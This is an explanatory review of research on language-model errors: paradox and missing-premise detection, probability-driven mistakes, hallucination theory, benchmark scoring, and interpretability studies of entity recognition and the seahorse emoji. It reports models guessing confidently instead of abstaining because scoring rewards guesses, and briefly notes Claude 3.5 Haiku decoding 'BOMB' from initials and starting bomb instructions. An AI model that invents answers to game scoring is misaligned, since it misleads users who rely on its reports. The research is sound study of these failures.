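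For *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) built 144 groups of four to six statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle. Each of the four possible answers ("true", "false", "underdetermined" and "inconsistent") was correct for 36 groups. The prompt explained all four.

Four open models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the groups with no solution, but also for 43% of the groups with at least one. Because three-quarters of the groups had a solution, only about a third of the "inconsistent" answers were correct.

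Bae made two more versions of the puzzles that have exactly one solution. The first replaced some of the references with fixed values, which broke the circle. "Inconsistent" answers fell by 31 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 32% to 72%. The second kept the logic but expressed it as ordinary conditions, with no statements about truth. "Inconsistent" answers fell by 36 points, but accuracy dropped to 18%, so these problems were harder, even though the models rarely called them inconsistent.

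The models recognized 64% of the groups with no solution as inconsistent, but only 16% after Bae rewrote those groups as ordinary conditions. The models seem to have been responding to circular talk about truth more than detecting contradictions.

The effect ranged from 12 points for two of the models to 57 for Gemma 2. When Bae reran 256 questions one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same, although the average gap between the circular and noncircular versions hardly changed.

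In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) found a similar tendency in Gemma 3 4B. The model classified 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It got 55.3% right and used "paradoxical" too often.

Models do better on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models largely recognized the problem, including in sentences they were unlikely to have memorized. However, the models' written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox and applied a known rule.

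### What a better test of paradoxes would need

The evidence on true paradoxes is limited. Bae tested models that are small or fairly old, Lee tested only one model, and Moore's paradox is not a logical contradiction. These results don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 give a definite answer to a question that has none.

Bae recommends including circular puzzles that have solutions, so that a model cannot get full marks by always answering "paradox". A researcher could adapt the three versions of the barber puzzle to an unfamiliar setting, such as a club whose secretary emails all and only the members who do not email themselves, and give credit only for getting all three right. A model that always answered "paradox" would score zero, and one that guessed each time among the three possible answers would succeed about 4% of the time.

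Some prompts should not mention that a question might be inconsistent, since ordinary users don't raise that possibility. Testers should also ask for an explanation, to distinguish models that derive the contradiction from those that only recognize a famous puzzle.

### Missing premises

Researchers have tested missing information much more thoroughly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for reasons that include unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, questions of opinion and missing details. The researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

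The unanswerable mathematics and science problems were created by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many does he have left?" would become "How many does he have left?" Some of the original problems are well known, so a model could supply the missing numbers from memory. That would be another case of a model answering a familiar question instead of the one it was given.

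No model was reliably best. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting them reason longer raised accuracy on questions that had answers but generally made abstention worse. The judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

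*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) finds that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens for questions with a missing premise as for well-defined questions. They often noticed the gap early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. Non-reasoning models identified the gap quickly and gave shorter responses. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can recognize that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

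Arena's explanation for the results on nonsense questions may apply here too. If developers mostly reward reasoning models for solving problems that have answers, the models would rarely be rewarded for abstaining.

Reasoning gave more mixed results in the later tests of false claims and nonsense questions. Those tests changed a setting within one model, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. False claims also differ from incomplete problems, because a model can check a claim against what it knows but cannot recover a number the user left out by reasoning about the problem.

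### How the two categories differ

A counting question has one correct answer, which a short program can check. The size and direction of an error can also help distinguish one failure mode from another.

A program can also check small logic puzzles by trying every combination of true and false. Six statements have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Finding one that works proves that the puzzle has a solution, but proving that it is inconsistent requires ruling out all 64. A model that stops searching early can therefore mistake a difficult puzzle for a paradox.

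Paradoxes in ordinary language are also harder to grade than counting questions, because the contradiction can depend on details that the question leaves out. If a version of the barber paradox omits where the barber lives, "he lives in another village" is a reasonable reply. Counting questions can be ambiguous too, but agreeing on what to count usually resolves this.

Code can help with both categories. Yehudai and colleagues recommend it for counting, and Bae suggests translating circular statements into conditions for a separate logic program to solve. The model still has to detect when it needs the program and translate the question correctly. If the question leaves out a necessary premise, such as a dog's weight, even a perfect program cannot supply it.

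## Theory: errors predicted from how models are trained

Most of the categories so far began with someone noticing a wrong answer. Other researchers first predicted errors, either from how models are trained or from hypotheses in psychology, and then built tests to look for them. Predicting an error before testing for it makes it harder to adjust the description of the error to fit the results.

### Predictions from next-word prediction

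In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected the task language models are trained on to leave traces that show up as errors in other tasks. Models learn to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression), and people then use them to sort lists and decode messages. The paper compares this to the human body. The basic mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, and some biologists blame this for back pain in humans, who walk on two.

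Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and P(output) measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If a task has only one correct answer, P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, so P(output) should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so wrong answers keep some probability.

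Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose a message contains "punagrq" and a model estimates that "chanted" fits those letters 10 times as well as "changed" does. If "changed" is 30 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, the model will favor "changed" by 3 to 1 and get the word wrong. GPT-4 made this mistake when the correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons".

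McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about tasks with a single correct answer. Models should do better when that answer is a likely piece of text. They should also do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple rare ones, because more training on a task makes their estimates more accurate. Likely inputs should sometimes improve performance too, but less reliably, because models can often handle inputs they have never seen.

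### Ciphers, lists and birthdays

The preprint tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2024 version in the journal *PNAS* added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and used 11 tasks, including ciphers, sorting, counting, multiplication and recalling birthdays. In the tasks that used sentences, the likely sentences came from a news service. To make the unlikely ones, the researchers had a program replace some words with less expected ones, then shuffled the result. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

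| Task | What varied | More probable (%) | Less probable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Output | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Output | 97 | 53 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Output | 83 | 2 |
| Encode in rot-13 | Input | 21 | 11 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42 | 23 |

In the main comparison, output probability had a statistically significant effect for every model on every task, except for Claude 3 forming acronyms and Gemini 1.0 decoding ciphers. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers correctly in any condition.

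Models also counted lists of words more accurately when the total was a multiple of 10, since round numbers are common in text. This is better evidence that a number's frequency affects accuracy than the overall correlation between the two, because small numbers are both more common and easier to count to.

The clearest result on task frequency comes from decoding messages in which every letter has been shifted along the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 25. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly for each of these shifts, and less than 3% for any other. When it failed, it often produced a famous phrase, such as "To be or not to be" for a message about a doctor of humanities.

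The frequency of rot-13 remains a better explanation for GPT-4's success with it than its symmetry. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13 because 13 is half of 26, which is an advantage, but GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this symmetry.

The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks but had a large effect on birthdays, which a model can only recall. This fits the prediction that input probability would "sometimes" matter. Such a prediction is hard to refute, though McCoy and colleagues did say in advance that it should matter when a model needs experience with that specific input.

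Equal accuracy on common and rare versions of a task would be evidence against the theory, if the task were hard enough for the model to make errors. Claude 3 came closest to this, with good results on some rare shifts, but it was still most accurate on a shift of 13.

The results are weaker evidence that next-word prediction itself causes these effects. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the probability of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. They also did not test people on the same tasks. People read likely sentences more easily and may show a smaller version of the same effects.

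### Reasoning models and later tests

A year after the preprint, the same team tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of task frequency almost disappeared at first, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy. On a harder sorting task, which used only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it was almost always right on both. A rare task can therefore be harder for a model without leading to more errors.

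Probability is only part of the explanation, however. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses ciphers to separate the effect of how common a task is from the effect of how many steps it takes. It finds effects of probability and memorization, but also signs of real reasoning.

More recent evidence comes from programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems in each of five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but the best result in any of the obscure languages was 11.2%, even when the models could see error messages and try again.

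The apparent effect of task frequency is very large, but part of it may come from the languages themselves, which their inventors made difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Accuracy also did not simply rise with the number of public projects in a language. The 11.2% was for Befunge-98, which had 86 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the best result for Brainfuck, which had 2,028, was 6.2%.

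In the follow-up *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models run code and edit files. GPT-5.4 then solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. It evidently knew Brainfuck's rules well enough to write such programs, and its main difficulty was producing the unfamiliar code directly. The theory implies that moving the work into a common language should help.

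Models also tend towards likely outputs when they write code from images. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) reports that they often complete the expected pattern instead of the one shown. This bias was lower when the models reasoned for longer, but they determined the length of their own reasoning on each example, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

Some errors need an explanation other than probability. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that leading models often fail to copy a long string of 0s and 1s exactly. The paper traces the failures to the way models represent a token's position, and models with a different position scheme copied much more accurately. Some difficulty would also fit the theory, because such strings are unlikely text. McCoy and colleagues list a model's design among the things that shape it, but their three predictions concern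 only probability.

### Human biases as hypotheses

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, took their hypotheses from psychology. They started with a known human bias, guessed what a similar error would look like in a model, and changed prompts to try to trigger it. They then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong answers contained the predicted error.

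One such bias is attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. A professor who is asked whether a job candidate will get tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's talk was. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code, would take a similar shortcut by following a function's name instead of its description. For example, they asked it to write a function called "product_plus_2" that sums its inputs.

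The test used 90 prompts with function names that conflicted with the task. Codex had solved all the tasks without these names, so the starting accuracy was 100% by design. Adding the name reduced accuracy to between 4.4% and 4.6%, depending on where the name appeared. Codex wrote the function that the name suggested in 52% to 80% of cases. Checking for this specific error matters because a confusing prompt could lower accuracy in many other ways.

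Jones and Steinhardt then used the same idea to look for a more dangerous error. They asked Codex to delete only the files that used every software package on a list. An easier task is to delete files that use any of the packages, or just the first. With one or two packages, Codex wrote correct code 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of the programs it wrote deleted the wrong files.

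These experiments show that human biases can suggest useful tests, but not that models and people make the errors for the same reason. Jones and Steinhardt note that functions on GitHub may match their names more often than they match their written descriptions. If so, Codex was producing likely code, as McCoy and colleagues would expect.

Another of their tests supports this reading. Programmers usually square numbers before adding them, so Codex should make more errors when asked to add first and then square. Across 12 combinations of operations, reversing the usual order cut the number Codex got right from six to two. In three-quarters of the cases where the reversal led to an error, Codex wrote the usual version. Jones and Steinhardt took this hypothesis from the human tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, but it is also a prediction about how the frequency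 of tasks in training text affects errors.

A single hypothesis fails if the predicted error does not appear, but it is much harder to test whether human biases are a good source of hypotheses in general. The paper describes four biases that inspired successful tests. Readers cannot tell from these how often such guesses fail or whether another source would do better.

McCoy and colleagues object that tests designed for people tend to find the weaknesses that models share with people and miss the others. For example, few psychologists would think to check whether someone decodes likely sentences better than unlikely ones. Biases can also differ between models and people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills found different patterns in the two for errors such as the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable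 than one of them alone.

### A lower limit on invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training leads to false statements even if every document in the training text is true. They begin with an easier task than writing true statements, which is recognizing them. Suppose half of a set of statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A base model can act as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If E is the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements, the threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

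err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is the classifier's error rate on the question "Is it valid?". The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

Whenever the classifier accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability of more than 1/|E|, which adds to the model's error rate. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still generates rejected statements, as a group, as often as they occur in the training distribution, so most of that group's probability has to go to errors. The factor of 2 arises because each of the classifier's two kinds of mistake can occur on only half of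 the test.

The bound is weak unless plausible errors greatly outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, which makes the result stronger because false documents would add further errors. But it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, though it gives up calibration to do so, because "I don't know" is much rarer in ordinary text than in its output.

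### Facts seen only once

The theory gives a more specific prediction for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Suppose a training text states people's birthdays ten times: five times for Einstein, twice for Marie Curie and once each for three other people. Three of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 30%.

Statisticians use this rate to estimate what a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all. Here, the estimated chance that the next birthday statement concerns someone new is about 30%. A calibrated base model generates statements about such people too, but the birthdays in them can only be guesses.

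In this model of arbitrary facts, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. That is only approximately true, and only for very large N. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% before subtracting δ. With one million, it is less than 8%.

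In the theory, an ideal learner remembers everything it has seen, even once, so singletons are not the facts it gets wrong. The singleton rate only estimates how much the learner has not seen. Real models do much worse than this ideal. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM missed most questions even when about ten documents linked the subject to the answer. The theory explains why some errors must remain in a calibrated base model, but many errors on obscure facts are due to imperfect learning.

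The proof also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely before the model sees the fact. Many real facts are easier to guess. Someone's name, for example, gives clues about their nationality.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind an earlier bound of this type, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It points out that, without an additional assumption about probabilities, the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out. It also separates whether a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from how often it must, and gives new lower bounds on that rate.

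Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task rather than to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of D's in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. This explanation agrees with the evidence that written steps can help models count letters.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

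Suppose a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or abstaining earns 0, guessing earns 0.25 points on average, so the model should guess. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, so the model should abstain.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 1 | Average score, penalty of 9 |
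|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, each wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 for 90%.

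"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, but could still score a response with invented details higher than an honest "I don't know". The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would therefore do little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

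The proposal works only if a model's confidence reflects how likely its answers are to be right. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after further training. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only half the time will keep guessing when it should abstain.

### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score takes away as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a correct one, and does not penalize abstaining. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

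The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly. The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis announcements, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Date | Guessed when it could not answer correctly (%) |
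|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | October 2026 | 4 |

If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, a benchmark that counts only correct answers ranks them equally, even if one guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions and the other on 4%. Those wrong guesses make up 23.6% and 1.6% of all questions. Subtracting them from the correct answers gives the models scores of about 36 and 58.

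A model with a low rate is not necessarily knowledgeable. In an earlier set of results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so results from before then are not directly comparable with later ones.

The differences between leading models support the claim that models do not have to guess so often. Scoring alone does not easily explain these differences, since all these developers compete on much the same benchmarks. Some may put more weight on avoiding false answers. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang wrote their paper at OpenAI, whose model had the highest rate of the four, so recognizing the incentive has evidently not been enough to remove it.

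A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same questions, penalizing errors in only one copy. If both copies then guessed equally often, that would count against the theory.

Even a positive result would leave some patterns unexplained. Jung and Gonen found that models invented meanings for nonexistent terms more readily than they invented dates. Right-or-wrong scoring rewards both kinds of guess, so it does not explain the difference on its own.

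## Evidence from inside the model

How developers train and score models can explain why models guess, but not why the same model declines to answer one question and invents an answer to the next. To find out, some researchers examine the calculations a model performs before it produces a word, then alter them to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

Between reading a prompt and writing an answer, a model works with long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases. On this view, the more a text has to do with Texas, the further its activations lie in the "Texas" direction.

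Finding these directions is difficult because models represent more concepts than they have individual units, so each unit takes part in many unrelated concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and each a is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training penalizes the network for using many directions at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features and label them by reading the texts in which they are active.

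A feature that is active before an error may be a side effect of whatever caused the error. To test this, researchers suppress the feature, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and check whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features, it answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the state's name.

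### Whether a name is familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model knows about from names it does not. They prompted two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

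Researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, then picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". A reader would easily guess who "Michael Joordan" was, so the second feature seems to respond to unfamiliar names, even when the model knows plenty about the person.

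Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the model so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

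The drop in refusals when the researchers removed the direction is the most informative of these results, because it shows that the model normally relies on that direction. To strengthen a feature, they added a direction about twice as large as the model's entire activation at that point. A change that large shows what the feature can do, but not how much it matters in normal use.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature also interfered with recall by making the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name, even if the name was well known. But when the model was asked directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes", and changing the features had only a small effect on its answer.

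These features appear in base models, which suggests that later training taught the chat model to act on a signal that already existed. But the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result for the smallest model may overstate how much a single direction matters.

### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, mapped which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt, and tested the results by intervening in the original model.

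Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the same thing was asked as a chat question, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, so the model can answer.

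| Name in the question | Known-name features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | Active | Suppressed | "Basketball" |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Names a paper he did not write |

When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. His name seems to have activated the model's features for known names, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

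This would explain why a model can still give wrong answers about a famous subject. For example, a question about Dante's grandchildren contains a familiar name, which could switch off the default refusal even if the model has no information about his grandchildren.

Other interventions gave mixed results. Activating the known-name features made Haiku say that Batkin played a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

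Like the entries in a hand-made archive, these examples are not a representative sample. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that this kind of error can happen in Haiku, but not what share of Haiku's invented answers come from it.

The method is also poor at explaining why something did not happen. In one test, Haiku decoded the word "BOMB" from the initials of other words and began to explain how to make a bomb before stopping. The map of active features did not show why the refusal features had stayed almost inactive at first. Many errors also consist of something not happening, such as the model failing to check a premise or notice a changed detail.

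A follow-up, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extends the work to Arabic. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and interventions on its features still worked on this false belief. Evidently, the model can recognize a name and still have learned something false about it. Pushing the Arabic features to at least three times their normal strength also produced stray words in German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch, which is another reason to be cautious about results from very strong interventions.

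### Predicting errors from internal signals

If a model's activations differ before right and wrong answers, software could use them to warn users. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a smaller Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It was also more active before wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, its activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

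*H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its basic computing units, are enough to predict invented answers accurately. In *CrossHallu* (2026), detectors based on activations did less well, scoring between 65% and 80% on the same scale as Ferrando's feature across six models tested in English. Such detectors would miss many errors or flag many correct answers.

A signal may predict an event without being related to its cause. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that researchers push off topic by altering their activations. The models sometimes stop mid-answer and start again. In 146 such episodes, certain features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in episodes without a correction. In the example the paper illustrates, their activity began to change before the model wrote that it had made a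 mistake.

That looks like an internal error detector, but the model may have been responding only to the text already in its answer, because the researchers could also trigger a restart just by placing off-topic text there.

### Keeping count in order to break lines

Studies of internal activity can also show how a model succeeds at a task similar to one it often fails. In text with lines of limited width, a model that predicts the next token also has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

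The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compare the total with the line width and judge whether the next word will fit. Suppose the width is 40 characters and the line already has 34. A space and "the" would bring it to 38, so "the" fits. A space and "counting" would bring it to 43, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the activations for the running count lie along a curve, with nearby counts close together. Different features are active on different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Other parts of the model transform the curve to calculate how much room is left. Interventions supported this account. The researchers also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

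The study found that Haiku had learned the lengths of its tokens and could keep a running total of characters, which contradicts the idea that models cannot count characters because they receive only tokens. But the fact that "berry" has five letters does not show how many of them are r's, so a model could break lines well and still miscount the r's in "strawberry".

A model can also break lines correctly when its character count is slightly off. In the example above, a model that counted 32 or 36 characters instead of 34 would make the same decision about both words, but it would be wrong if asked how many characters were on the line. Good line breaks are therefore weak evidence that a model counts exactly.

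The study also does not establish that the same mechanism operates when a user asks how many items are in a list. Researchers could test this by shifting the internal count while the model answers such a question and checking whether the answer changes by the same amount.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) examined several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that size alone did not determine how well a model broke lines. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (HarmlessAI, 2026) repeated part of Anthropic's work on open models and reported a disagreement with its findings, so some details may be specific to Haiku.

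### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 several chatbots stated that there was one and then printed other symbols in its place. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT producing a long, confused series of emojis and corrections, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

These chatbots wrongly said that the seahorse emoji existed, and they also printed the wrong symbol. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations for the first error from Theia Vogel, who published an analysis of the problem. Models may have learned the misconception from the many people who share it, or they may have made a reasonable but wrong guess because many other sea animals have emojis.

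Vogel investigated the second error with the logit lens. A model normally turns only its final activations into a choice of token. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there (Oliver's Notes, *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*). In the late layers, Vogel found a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", which is what the model would need if the symbol existed.

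To choose a token, the model compares its final activations with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results, and the tokens with the highest totals become the most likely. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that this goes wrong because no token matches the combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", so a similar token gets the highest total.

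A simplified example uses three numbers, for "emoji", "sea creature" and "horse". Suppose the model's final activations are (2, 1, 1).

| Possible output | Emoji | Sea creature | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tropical fish emoji | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the first row is unavailable, the horse and the fish tie for first place. After the model prints one of them, that symbol becomes part of its input, so it can then detect the mistake.

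Claude Opus 4.5 answered four times in Opper's *Can you type the seahorse emoji*, a software company's poll of AI models. Each time it printed a horse emoji, then a squid or a seal, and then wrote that no standard seahorse emoji exists. The poll still recorded all four answers as "yes".

This explanation fits the symptoms well, but the logit lens only reads activations. A stronger test would be to suppress the "horse" part of the combination and check whether the model then prints a fish more often.

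Newer models do better when the question is direct. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly answered no, while the older GPT-5 answered that the emoji was official. In Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji*, five of six models answered no. The sixth, Kimi K2.5, gave the character code for the seal emoji.

The models do worse when the prompt assumes that the seahorse emoji exists. Opper reports that GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model praised the designs in a poll comparing different companies' seahorse emojis. When Opper asked for a message containing the emoji, all six models voted to "present" it, although Claude Opus 4.6 and one other noted that it does not exist. These were single runs in which the models had to choose from set options, and they included no model released after early 2026. But the pattern resembles Jung and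 Gonen's results for invented terms.

One possible reason is that a model can use the same fact in separate ways. *J-Space* describes an experiment with the Jacobian lens, a newer Anthropic technique for finding the concepts a model is working with. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and altered its representation of the passage's language. Claude then answered "Victor Hugo", a French author, to a question that depended on the language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. Similarly, a model might use the fact that an emoji doesn't exist when asked about it directly, but not when asked to print it.

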